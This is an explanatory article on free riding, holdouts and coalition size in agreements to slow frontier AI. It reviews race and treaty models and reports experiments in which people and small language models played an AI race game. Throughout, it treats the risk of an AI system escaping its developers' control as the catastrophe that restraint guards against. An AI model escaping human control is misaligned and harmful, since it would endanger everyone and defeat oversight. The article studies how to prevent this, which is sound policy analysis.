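# Free riding and non-signatories in agreements to restrain frontier AI

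## What is free riding on AI restraint?

A company or state free rides on AI restraint when it benefits from other developers' decision to hold back the most capable AI systems but refuses to hold back itself. Restraint is a deliberate limit on the pace or scale of development at the frontier, which consists of the most capable systems that exist at a given time. Proposals differ in how much restraint they involve. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for "pacing", in which companies keep training models but improve them more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Amodei heads Anthropic, a leading American AI company. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt dangerous advances altogether by restricting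 the scale of AI training and some kinds of research. Under either plan, the limits bind only the companies or states that accept them.

### Who pays and who benefits

Economists call a good public when its suppliers cannot keep anyone from enjoying it and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others. Anomaly (2009), in a review of Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, gives clean air and the eradication of a disease as examples that cross borders. A lower risk of AI catastrophe has the same two properties. If slower development makes an AI system less likely to escape its developers' control and do harm across the world, everyone is safer, including the staff of a company that refused to slow down. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust to hold training data, describes the safety of AI systems as a public good on which developers could free ride.

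Only those who hold back give up revenue, and perhaps their lead. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars when their chief executives supported a slowdown in September 2026, and that AI stocks fell that week.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* sets out the reasoning that follows from such a split between cost and benefit. Applied to an AI company, the reasoning is that if the others hold back, the company shares in the added safety without stopping, and if they don't, stopping alone won't make the world safe. Either way, it does better to carry on. If every company reasons this way, there is no restraint, and if only some do, they free ride on the safety the rest provide.

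That argument assumes that one contributor makes little difference, which is doubtful when only a handful of companies are at the frontier. The incentive to free ride is then weaker, but it remains. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that compete for a commercial prize while a catastrophe at any one of them would ruin them all. With three equal labs, each takes into account only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, because the other two thirds fall on its rivals, but it keeps the whole benefit of arriving earlier. In the model's main scenario, the three labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A rule that bound all three would lengthen this to 69 months. Both durations depend on illustrative inputs, so they are less reliable than the mechanism.

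An AI developer that stays out of an agreement avoids having to slow down, and it also gains ground on every developer that does. Outsiders to a climate agreement don't get this second benefit. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of only the 38 wealthiest countries, and as Anomaly recounts, this gave more than 150 others an incentive to free ride. But a country that stayed out mainly saved the cost of cleaner energy. With AI, the more the leaders hold back, the more an outsider can gain by continuing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the resulting attitude among states, which benefit when others restrict dangerous AI but would rather keep their own advantages.

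Many people call this situation a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if nobody defected. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* used the term for AI companies in July 2026, and Martin used it again in September. But Martin attributes a different attitude to the companies, that neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. A company with that attitude would hold back if it could trust its rivals to do the same. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, a 1999 article on environmental treaties, stresses the importance of this difference. An agreement can last without an enforcer if each party wants to do what the others are doing, but not if the parties are in a prisoner's dilemma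 that they play only once.

Which of the two games AI developers are in may depend on how dangerous they think frontier AI is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can each speed up or pause at any moment, where a disaster would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels, either racing or mutual restraint can sustain itself, so the outcome depends on whether the firms trust each other. When the risk is high enough, only mutual restraint can. An outsider that is as afraid as the signatories therefore has less reason to free ride than the simple argument suggests, but one that is less afraid, or that thinks the signatories exaggerate the risk, still has a strong reason to.

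### Cheats, holdouts, bystanders and new entrants

Four kinds of actor could wreck an agreement, and they call for different responses, but discussions often conflate them. A cheat is a signatory that breaks the terms it accepted. *The AI Risk Spectrum* raises the possibility that states will sign and then continue through classified programs or private companies. Verification is the natural response to a cheat, since the signatory has at least agreed to rules that inspectors can check.

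A holdout is a company or state outside the agreement whose refusal to join matters because it has, or could get, the capability the agreement restricts. The members' inspections do not cover it, and it breaks no promise by carrying on. The members can only make joining more attractive, make staying out less attractive, or deny the holdout what it needs. Barrett thought that states had an exemplary record of complying with the treaties they signed, but that deterring free riders was the hardest problem in treaty-making to fix. Compliance with AI agreements may be worse than with other treaties, because a secret training run could benefit a cheat far more than most treaty violations do.

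Most non-signatories would be states with too little AI capacity to matter, not cheats or holdouts. Anomaly observes that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little greenhouse gas to affect the climate significantly, whatever they do. The same is true of frontier AI for a state with no large data centers and few AI researchers. It benefits from the safety without giving anything up, so it is strictly speaking a free rider, but its absence is no cause for concern. The number of members is therefore a poor measure of an AI agreement. Five parties could be enough if they were the only states able to build the systems in question, and the absence of any one of them could make an agreement with 190 parties fail.

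A new entrant is an actor that reaches the frontier only after the others have made their agreement. It might be a state that was not invited or a company that did not yet exist. Restraint makes it easier for a new entrant to catch up, because the frontier advances slowly or not at all. Negotiators can identify today's holdouts by looking at who has the capability, but they have to guess who the new entrants will be. The longer the agreement is meant to last, the more they have to guess.

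### Ten out of eleven

Early popular writing on the subject used climate change as a model. Gizmodo, for example, compared AI with the Paris Agreement, under which some countries could cut their emissions and others free ride on the result. The comparison works well for describing who benefits, but less well for describing how the contributions add up.

If ten of eleven factories that pollute a river equally stop polluting, pollution falls by 91 percent and the fish may well recover. But if eleven projects can each build an AI system that could escape human control and ten of them stop, the eleventh can still build its system, and the resulting catastrophe would harm everyone, including the ten that stopped. This is a weakest-link risk, meaning a shared danger whose size depends on the least careful actor. As Anomaly summarizes Barrett's book, slowing climate change takes the combined effort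 of some or most countries, while eradicating polio takes the effort of all of them.

How closely AI fits the polio pattern depends on how dangerous each project is and whether the projects share flaws. If each of the eleven independently has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 69 percent. It falls to 10 percent if ten stop, so even an incomplete agreement greatly reduces the risk. If the chance per project is 80 percent, catastrophe is almost certain with eleven projects and still 80 percent likely with one. Stopping ten also hardly changes the odds if all eleven use the same methods and would fail for the same reason, even when the risk per project is small. People who expect almost any project to lose control of a sufficiently capable system will therefore see little value in ten abstentions beyond a possible delay, while people who expect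 most projects to turn out fine will see a lot.

Economists model the problem in different ways. Fudenberg and Koh let the risk depend on how far the more capable of two firms is ahead of safety research, so a pause by the firm that is behind doesn't change the risk. In Gan's main scenario, the labs' hazards add up, so three labs moving at the same speed each contribute a third of the total, which is closer to the example of the factories on the river.

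Careful developers might also offset a careless one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects well-built AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. If that is right, the eleventh project is less dangerous if ten careful ones exist. But this defense presumably requires the careful developers to stay near the frontier, and a strict agreement would make that difficult if the eleventh kept going.

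The weakest-link pattern applies to loss of control and other disasters that would spread to everyone. A lead over a rival does not protect against the rival's system escaping control. Lost market share and lost military advantage work differently, because one side's loss is the other side's gain. A company that overtakes its restrained rivals takes their customers, and a state that does so may come to threaten its neighbors. These harms grow with the outsider's relative strength, and a comfortable lead protects against them.

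A state's fear of catastrophe can also conflict with its fear of falling behind. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal on pacing that leaves it permanently in second place. A government could therefore fully share the fear of catastrophe and still stay out. Similarly, Amodei rejects a complete pause because he believes authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI.

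### Counting companies and counting states

The number of actors depends on what one counts. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists AI labs, technology companies, universities, nations and open-source communities, and calls the total large and growing. Few of them could build a frontier system, and many of those that could are in the same country. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary set of safety controls and audits that, as Gan notes, does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Because all six companies are American, they count as only one actor if one counts states.

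*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, says that each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Barrett explains that even a one-shot prisoner's dilemma has a cooperative solution if a third party enforces the agreement. A government that can bind its own companies can enforce an agreement they could not sustain themselves, so that they act as one, but states have no such enforcer above them.

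A government may or may not use that power. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, recalls that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. That action controlled the sale of finished models, which is easier to observe than the pace of research inside a company. Counting by states also makes each decision more consequential, because a government that leaves an agreement can release all of its companies at once.

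### The inputs, and the question they raise

Four technical terms help explain who can become a holdout or a new entrant. Training compute is the processing power used to train a model, and developers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download and modify. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

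Compute comes from chips and data centers, physical things that a supplier can refuse to sell. Weights and outputs are information, which spreads more easily. Axios reports a fear among American companies and policymakers that Chinese open-weight models are closing the gap with the frontier and putting advanced capabilities beyond the control of any single company or government.

The central question is therefore whether an agreement to restrain frontier AI needs all the capable actors, most of them, or only those that control the inputs. On a strict weakest-link view, it needs all of them. Most could be enough if each project adds to the total danger, or if the time gained is valuable in itself. If nobody can reach the frontier without chips that a few companies and states control, those companies and states could stop a holdout from getting there even if it never signs.

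## Does a race become more dangerous with more competitors?

When only some developers join an agreement, the others go on racing with fewer rivals. Whether that makes the race safer depends on how the number of competitors affects the care each one takes. Several formal models support the common guess that more competitors mean more danger, but in others two rivals take greater risks than ten. The results differ mainly because the modelers make different assumptions about how much danger one developer adds to the total and what a developer still has to lose if it comes second.

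### Why a likely loser cuts corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents a short model that most later papers on AI races cite. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. When μ is large, capability affects who wins much more than skimping on precautions does.

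Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival winning, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. The probability that its AI causes a disaster also rises by ε, but this matters only if the team would have won anyway, so it loses ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

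With μ and e both equal to 1, that comes to 50 percent for two teams, 80 percent for five and 90 percent for ten. The gain from cutting corners is the same for any number of teams, but the expected harm to the team that cuts them falls as the number rises. A team with nine rivals has little reason to worry about the safety of its system, because it will probably lose and the system will never matter.

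Extra teams also raise the risk if every team knows every other team's capability. The most capable team then always wins, and it takes more precautions the further ahead it is. With more teams, the runner-up tends to be closer behind, so the leader takes fewer precautions.

Adding teams can reduce the danger in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Strong teams are then careful and only weak ones take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. For e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the paper's formula gives a 3 percent chance of disaster with two teams and about 1 percent with five. But the pressure on each team to take risks also grows as others join, and with ten teams the chance is 17 percent.

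In this model, only the winner's precautions affect the risk. An outsider that finishes second does no harm, however careless it was. This assumption fits a world in which the first powerful AI determines the outcome, but it doesn't fit the weakest-link case, where the eleventh project can cause a catastrophe whether or not it finishes first.

Gan also finds that more labs make the race more dangerous, using a model in which every lab's hazard counts. With N labs, each takes into account only 1/N of the danger, as long as the industry's total hazard at a given pace stays the same. An extra lab also gives each of the others one more rival to take the prize from. Gan assumes that three labs put 50 percent of their compute into capability research and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under those assumptions, two labs would put in 11 percent and face a 53 percent chance, while four or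 five would put in 95 percent, which is all the compute not reserved for safety, and face an 81 percent chance.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how dividing the same total resources among more firms affects the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When there are more firms, a larger share of the total goes to speed, which brings AGI sooner and makes it more likely to end in disaster.

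They also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only up to a critical market size. Above it, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win. Firms in that position would have reason to welcome a rule that bound everyone, and Bueno de Mesquita suggests this could explain why some AI companies ask for regulation while spending billions on racing.

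The same cutoff in the number of firms complicates the idea of restraining a race by rationing compute. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the arrival of AGI. When there are fewer firms than the cutoff, it can also make the race safer, because the firms spend some of the extra resources on safety, but above the cutoff it makes the race more dangerous.

### Why two rivals can be the worst case

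Polborn, one of those three economists, had reached a nearly opposite conclusion a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In the paper's model, each of N players chooses a looseness, x, with which to restrict its own version of a technology. A looser system is stronger in competition, but if the loosest system passes a threshold that nobody knows in advance, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Otherwise the players compete, and a player's chance of winning is its own x raised to the power α, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all players. When α is high, a small advantage in looseness greatly raises a player's chance of winning. The payoff is −1 for catastrophe, 0 for losing and π for winning, so π measures how much a player values winning relative to avoiding catastrophe.

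No player gains by being more careful than the loosest one, because the danger depends on the loosest one alone. In equilibrium they all choose the same x. What remains is whether any of them would go slightly further. With everyone level, each player wins with probability 1/N, and raising x by 1 percent adds α × (N − 1)/N² percentage points to that probability. Multiplied by π, this is the gain. The cost is the added chance of catastrophe times what the player would lose in one, which is 1 for the catastrophe itself plus the π/N it could otherwise expect from the contest. A player holds back only if the gain is no larger than the cost, which rearranges to

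(N − 1)/N² × π/(1 + π/N) × α ≤ survival elasticity.

The survival elasticity is the percentage by which the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls when x rises by 1 percent. If a 1 percent rise in x reduces that chance from 60 to 58.8 percent, a relative fall of 2 percent, the elasticity is 2. A larger left side means the next step has to be more dangerous before anyone declines to take it.

For π = 0.5 and α = 2, the left side is 0.20 with two players, 0.145 with five and 0.086 with ten. If risk rises in proportion to x, as in Polborn's numerical example, the chance of catastrophe is about 17, 13 and 8 percent. An extra rival makes a small advantage less likely to decide the contest, while a catastrophe is just as bad for a player however many others share it. With a single developer the left side is zero, since it has nobody to beat. The danger from competition is therefore greatest with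 two developers and falls as more join.

In this model, a partial agreement can make the race more dangerous. If eight of ten players left the race, the left side would rise from 0.086 to 0.20, and the remaining two would take more risk than the ten did. The competitive motive would disappear only if a ninth also left, leaving one player. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Gan, however, almost every withdrawal makes the race safer.

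Polborn's result holds only if π is at most 1, meaning that no player would accept an even gamble between victory and catastrophe. For π between 1 and 5, the same formula makes three players the worst case. The result also describes only the best equilibrium the players could settle on. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium too, because no player gains by keeping its precautions if all the others have dropped theirs. When α is large enough, it is the only equilibrium.

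The condition depends only on the highest π in the group. Four players who fear catastrophe and a fifth who cares much more about winning face the same danger as five players like the fifth. The four careful players loosen their restrictions because the danger is already at the fifth player's level and holding back would only make them lose the contest. An agreement among the four would have to hold despite this incentive.

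### What a loser still has to lose

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies when firms would stop voluntarily. Two firms develop at full speed until each decides to stop permanently. The risk of disaster depends only on the leader's progress and disappears once development ends, while both firms keep earning from what they have built. Each firm compares the rate at which disaster strikes with the percentage growth in its profit if it continued while its rival stood still. The stopping threshold is the first point at which that growth no longer exceeds the risk.

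If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, neither goes past that threshold in any equilibrium, because each knows that if it stops there, the other will see this and want to stop too. A footnote extends the argument to any number of firms. The last firm left prefers to stop even though no other firm remains to follow it, so each earlier firm can stop knowing that the rest will see it and stop as well. On this reasoning, a large number of competitors does not in itself prevent restraint, provided they can all watch one another.

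The number of firms does affect the disaster rate at which they would stop. In one of the paper's examples, the value of the prize grows with a firm's own technology at rate β, and γ measures how strongly a firm's share of the prize responds to a technological lead. With two equally advanced firms, the incentive to continue is β + γ/2. The paper covers only two firms, but applying the same share formula to n equally advanced firms gives β + γ(1 − 1/n), because a firm with a share of 1/n has the remaining 1 − 1/n to win. With β = 0.3 and γ = 1, a single firm would stop once the disaster rate reached 0.3, two firms at 0.8, five at 1.1 and ten at 1.2. However many joined, the threshold would stay below 1.3. More competitors therefore make this race more dangerous, but the second firm raises the threshold by more than all later firms combined.

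In Fudenberg and Koh's model the incentive to race rises with the number of firms, whereas in Polborn's it falls. This is because Fudenberg and Koh's firms care only about profit, so when more of them share the market, each has less to gain and also less to lose in a disaster. Polborn's players also value survival itself, even if they lose the race, and that value does not shrink as rivals appear. The left side of Polborn's condition equals α × (1 − 1/N) × π/(N + π). When π is very large, survival without victory is worth almost nothing by comparison and the last factor is close to 1. This leaves approximately α(1 − 1/N), which has the same form as the contest term γ(1 − 1/n).

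Gan's labs fall between the two. A lab that loses keeps some value, and the prize is worth three times that. In one variant, each lab adds its own fixed hazard instead of a share of a fixed total. The contest's part of the incentive then varies with the number of labs exactly as Polborn's expression does with π = 3, peaking at three labs. Beyond three labs, each lab may slow down as more join. Total risk still rises from one lab to five because hazards add up in Gan's model, while in Polborn's only the loosest system matters.

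So more rivals would make a company more reckless if it cared about little except its market share, but less reckless if its managers feared for their own lives. States may resemble Polborn's players more than companies do, since a government that loses the race still has a country to protect, unless it expects the winner to dominate it.

The number of competitors also affects how rivals respond when one of them holds back. UChicago Harris reports that in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, when a firm credibly commits to going slower, its competitors slow down too. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize and the number of labs, N. When one lab eases off slightly, the others slow down if the ratio of the prize to what a loser keeps is above N(N − 2), and speed up if it is below. With two labs the cutoff is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three labs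 it is 3, and with five it is 15. Rivals are therefore more likely to take advantage of a lab's restraint when there are more of them.

Fudenberg and Koh conjecture that something similar would happen if the runner-up's technology, and not just the leader's, added to the danger. A firm that stopped would then make the race safer for those still in it, which could embolden them to race for longer. This would be free riding in its plainest form.

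### Slow news and low trust

Those results on stopping assume that every firm knows immediately when another stops. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where the news arrives after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses ground to its rival and remains exposed to the danger its rival creates. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, although equilibria in which both stop also exist. If the average delay is short enough, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. But each would rather stop second, so they may continue past the threshold, by an amount that shrinks roughly in line with the delay.

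Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion in their September paper, which models firms that can pause and resume. They find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

Doubt about whether a rival would ever stop can do more harm than slow news. In the last part of *Racing to Ruin*, each firm thinks its rival may be irrational and never stop. If the probability that the rival is rational is low enough, both firms race forever in every equilibrium, even if both are in fact rational. At intermediate probabilities, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria. At high probabilities, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

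In the paper's numerical illustration, lack of trust makes restraint impossible only if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 12 percent. But racing is extremely dangerous in that illustration, which gives a rational firm a strong reason to stop. If racing were less dangerous, restraint would presumably require more trust. Faster news doesn't always help, because a firm then loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, and if both firms wait, neither stops.

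### The most reckless competitor

Each firm in a group of ten has to trust nine others, rather than just one in a group of two. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg described the problem of large groups as the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several actors can take a step that affects everyone, and each judges independently whether the step is wise, the actor with the most favorable judgment decides for all of them. Even if they all want what is best for the world, a larger group is more likely to include someone who badly underestimates the danger.

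If each actor has a 10% chance of refusing to comply, independently of the others, the chance that all comply is 81% for two actors, 59% for five and 35% for ten. Real developers do not decide independently, because they read much of the same evidence and many answer to the same government. The chance that all ten comply could therefore be well above 35%, or below it if one refusal prompts others.

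Polborn's finding that extra players reduce recklessness is compatible with the curse, because it applies when the highest π in the group stays fixed, and a larger group is more likely to include a player with a high π. If two players each have π = 0.1 and α = 2, and risk again rises in proportion to x, the chance of catastrophe is about 5 percent. Adding a third player of the same kind lowers it to 4 percent, while adding one with π = 0.5 raises it to 16 percent.

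The two effects can be combined. Suppose each player has an independent 10 percent chance of being reckless, the others have π = 0.1, and everyone knows who is who. Polborn's formula then gives these results:

| Competitors | Chance that none is reckless | Catastrophe risk if none is reckless | Average risk if the reckless have π = 0.5 | Average risk if the reckless have π = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
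| 2 | 81% | 5% | 7% | 12% |
| 5 | 59% | 3% | 7% | 20% |
| 10 | 35% | 2% | 6% | 25% |

If reckless competitors are only moderately reckless, the calming effect of adding competitors roughly cancels out the greater chance that one of them is reckless. If they are extremely reckless, the greater chance of including one outweighs the calming effect. A player with π = 5 would accept a five-in-six chance of catastrophe for a one-in-six chance of victory. Hardly anyone would do that knowingly, but a developer that thought the danger far smaller than the others did would behave in much the same way, and disagreements of that size about AI risk are common. The danger may therefore depend more on who joins the race than on how many join.

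### Experiments with people and language models

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), about 340 people raced in pairs. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and earned them a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won a large prize but could lose everything in a setback. The probability of a setback rose with the player's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

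The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. A separate test of people's appetite for risk also did not predict how they played. People were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. These last two patterns come from analyses the researchers had not planned, so they are weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction would be.

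If the patterns hold up, they suggest that greater danger may not produce restraint by itself, although it does in Fudenberg and Koh's models. They also suggest that a visible holdout could unsettle signatories who fall behind it. But a setback in this game hurts only the player who took the risk, so the players had no common safety on which to free ride. The experiment also had only two players, so it could not show the effect of adding a competitor.

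In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had two small OpenAI models play the same game in larger groups, running 180 races among three, four or five copies of a model. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither model showed a steady effect of group size. The design could not have isolated such an effect, because adding players also changed the payoffs in each round and the length of the instructions.

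It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules but only 37 percent of those about the current state of a race and 17 percent of those about expected payoffs. Telling a model that it represented a risk-loving rather than a very cautious executive raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, far more than any difference between group sizes.

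In the first five rounds of two-player races, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time, while the seven models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of play into eleven typical patterns. Human players showed all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 player followed one of just two. Copies of a single model are therefore a poor stand-in for a group of real developers, especially if the danger depends on the most reckless one, because they lack much of the variety that makes an unusually reckless developer likely.

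## How large can a voluntary agreement grow?

No authority can force a state to sign a treaty, so an agreement to restrain frontier AI would include only the states that prefer joining to staying out. Economists have studied how large voluntary agreements can grow since the 1980s, first for price-fixing cartels and later for environmental treaties. In the simplest models, about three states join, however many exist. Some treaties have attracted far more members, and the most successful one made it costly to stay out and paid poorer countries to join.

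### Why outsiders do better than members

The members of a cartel produce less to raise the price, and firms outside it sell at that higher price without cutting their output. D'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) prove in *On the stability of collusive price leadership* that when all firms have the same costs, an outsider always earns more than a member. A member may still lose by leaving, because its departure lowers the price every firm receives.

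They therefore call a cartel of k firms stable if it meets two conditions. It is internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, which would shrink the cartel to k − 1 firms. It is externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining, which would enlarge it to k + 1.

With a finite number of identical firms, at least one cartel size is always stable. Suppose that firms join one at a time, beginning with a single firm, for as long as joining raises their profits. When the next firm would rather stay out, no member wants to leave either, because the last firm to join gained by joining. The stable size can be very small. In an example from d'Aspremont and colleagues, it is three firms whenever the industry has at least four, so in an industry of a hundred firms the cartel would hardly affect the price.

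Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, applied similar reasoning to treaties. A treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Barrett concluded that such treaties can do little when many countries share the resource.

### The three-member result

A standard example shows why the number is small. Suppose n identical states each choose a level of effort q, such as how far to cut emissions or how much to slow AI development. Each state gains b from every unit of effort made by any state. It loses c × q²/2 from its own effort, so its loss from one more unit is about c × q, which rises as it does more.

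A state acting alone adds effort until the next unit costs as much as the state gains from it, which happens at q = b/c. A coalition of k members counts the gain to all its members, kb per unit, so each member chooses q = kb/c.

Now let one member leave. Its effort drops from kb/c to b/c, which saves it (k² − 1)/2, measured in units of b²/c. But total effort falls too. The leaver's own effort goes down by k − 1 steps of size b/c, and each of the k − 1 remaining members goes down by one step, because it now has one state fewer to take into account. The leaver therefore loses 2(k − 1) in the same units. Staying pays only if the saving is no larger than the loss:

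(k² − 1)/2 ≤ 2(k − 1), which rearranges to (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0.

This condition holds for one, two or three members and fails for any larger number, so the largest stable coalition has three members. A state on its own gains by pairing with another, and a third is indifferent between joining and staying out. The condition does not depend on the number of states, the benefit or the cost.

For ten states with b and c both equal to 1, the payoffs are as follows. Without any agreement, each state gets 9.5.

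| Members | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets | Penalty needed to keep it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 | none |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 | none |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 21.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 | 31.5 |

Each of the ten states would be five times better off in a full coalition than with no agreement, but would do even better by leaving the coalition. A coalition of three states achieves about 12 percent of the possible gain when there are ten states in total, and about 0.1 percent when there are a hundred.

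*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) finds coalitions of two or three members in a similar model of carbon emissions, and breaks ties in favor of the smaller number. If ten states can form several coalitions, they split into five pairs, and the average carbon price is double what it would be without cooperation but only a fifth of the efficient level. Studies of climate agreements almost always find coalitions that are either small or require little of their members, a pattern Nordhaus calls the small coalition paradox.

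### What the number depends on

Members in this example demand more of each other as the group grows. In a coalition of ten, each makes ten times the effort it would make alone. A member's saving from leaving rises with the square of the number of members, while its loss rises only in proportion to that number, so the saving soon exceeds the loss.

An all-or-nothing commitment, such as a pause, works differently. Suppose that each state that pauses loses 6.5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. Six states would not pause together, because each would lose 6.5 and gain only 6. Seven would, for a net gain of 0.5 each, and their coalition is stable because if one left, the other six would stop pausing too and the leaver would lose that gain. An eighth state would rather stay out, since it benefits from the seven pauses anyway. If the loss from pausing were only 1.5, the stable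 coalition would shrink to two, because fewer members would be enough to make pausing worthwhile and the rest could then free ride.

The standard example also leaves out the competitive advantage an AI developer gains by leaving the agreement. Each member of a two-state coalition is only 0.5 better off staying than leaving, so an advantage worth more than 0.5 would break up even a coalition of two.

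Barrett's second model reaches the same pessimistic conclusion even though its states meet year after year and can punish a defector by withdrawing their own effort. A punishment works in the model only if the states would not prefer to renegotiate and drop it when the time came to carry it out. Nordhaus points out that punishments of this kind also hurt the states that impose them. This is especially clear with AI, because signatories that responded to a holdout by racing again would bring back the danger they had agreed to avoid.

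### When every capable state is pivotal

For a weakest-link risk, the last state to restrain its AI development contributes more than the first. This clearly violates one assumption of the standard example, that a unit of effort is equally valuable whatever other states do.

In the earlier example, eleven AI projects each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If each project belongs to a different state, the first state to stop lowers the total risk only from 68.6 to 65.1 percent, while the last lowers it from 10 percent to zero.

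Suppose also that each state, by holding back, gives up 5 percent of what it would lose in a catastrophe. A state deciding for itself then holds back only if doing so lowers the risk by at least 5 percentage points, which happens when no more than six of the others carry on. An agreement with three members would fall apart, because each could leave and add only 4.3 points to the risk. With five members, nobody would want to leave and every outsider would want to join, so membership would grow to eleven. The difficulty is getting to five. Universal restraint and a race among all eleven are both stable in this example, so the problem is one of trust more than free riding.

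That is encouraging for an agreement among a few capable states. If one state doubts the danger and refuses to stop, the other ten still have good reason to hold back, because each would add 9 points to the risk by going ahead. But if each project has a 99 percent chance of ending in disaster, one holdout reduces the value of anyone else's restraint to about 1 point. That is less than the 5 points a state gives up by holding back, so the whole agreement collapses.

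The competitive advantage of being the only developer still advancing could also outweigh the full 10 points. And a state that knows the others need it can demand large concessions in return for signing.

### Making it costly to stay out

In the standard example, a penalty of 31.5 on outsiders would keep all ten states in the agreement. Nordhaus distinguishes penalties inside the game, such as polluting more because another state did, from penalties in another relationship, such as trade. Trade penalties can be stronger and don't require members to reverse their own pollution cuts.

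The climate club is built on this idea. Its members commit to a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus simulated it with 15 regions, four target prices from $12.50 to $100 per ton of carbon dioxide, and eleven tariff rates from 0 to 10 percent. In 38 of the 44 combinations of price and tariff, he found a coalition that no group of regions could gain by joining or leaving.

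At a tariff of zero, nobody joined at any target price. This is even worse than the three-member result, because the club sets its carbon price in advance. When a member leaves, the others don't lower their effort in response, so the leaver loses only the benefit of its own cuts. With tariffs, the results depended on how much the club asked:

| Target carbon price | Result |
|---|---|
| $25 | The club achieved all the possible gains with a tariff of 3 percent or more |
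| $50 | It achieved nearly all of them with a tariff of 5 percent or more |
| $100 | Some regions stayed out even at 10 percent |

At medium tariffs, a target carbon price of $100 produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than a target of $50. At the higher target, most regions preferred paying the tariff to joining, and the tariff did them little harm because so few members charged it. A stricter agreement can therefore achieve less than a moderate one, which is a reason to think a slowdown might include more states than a complete pause.

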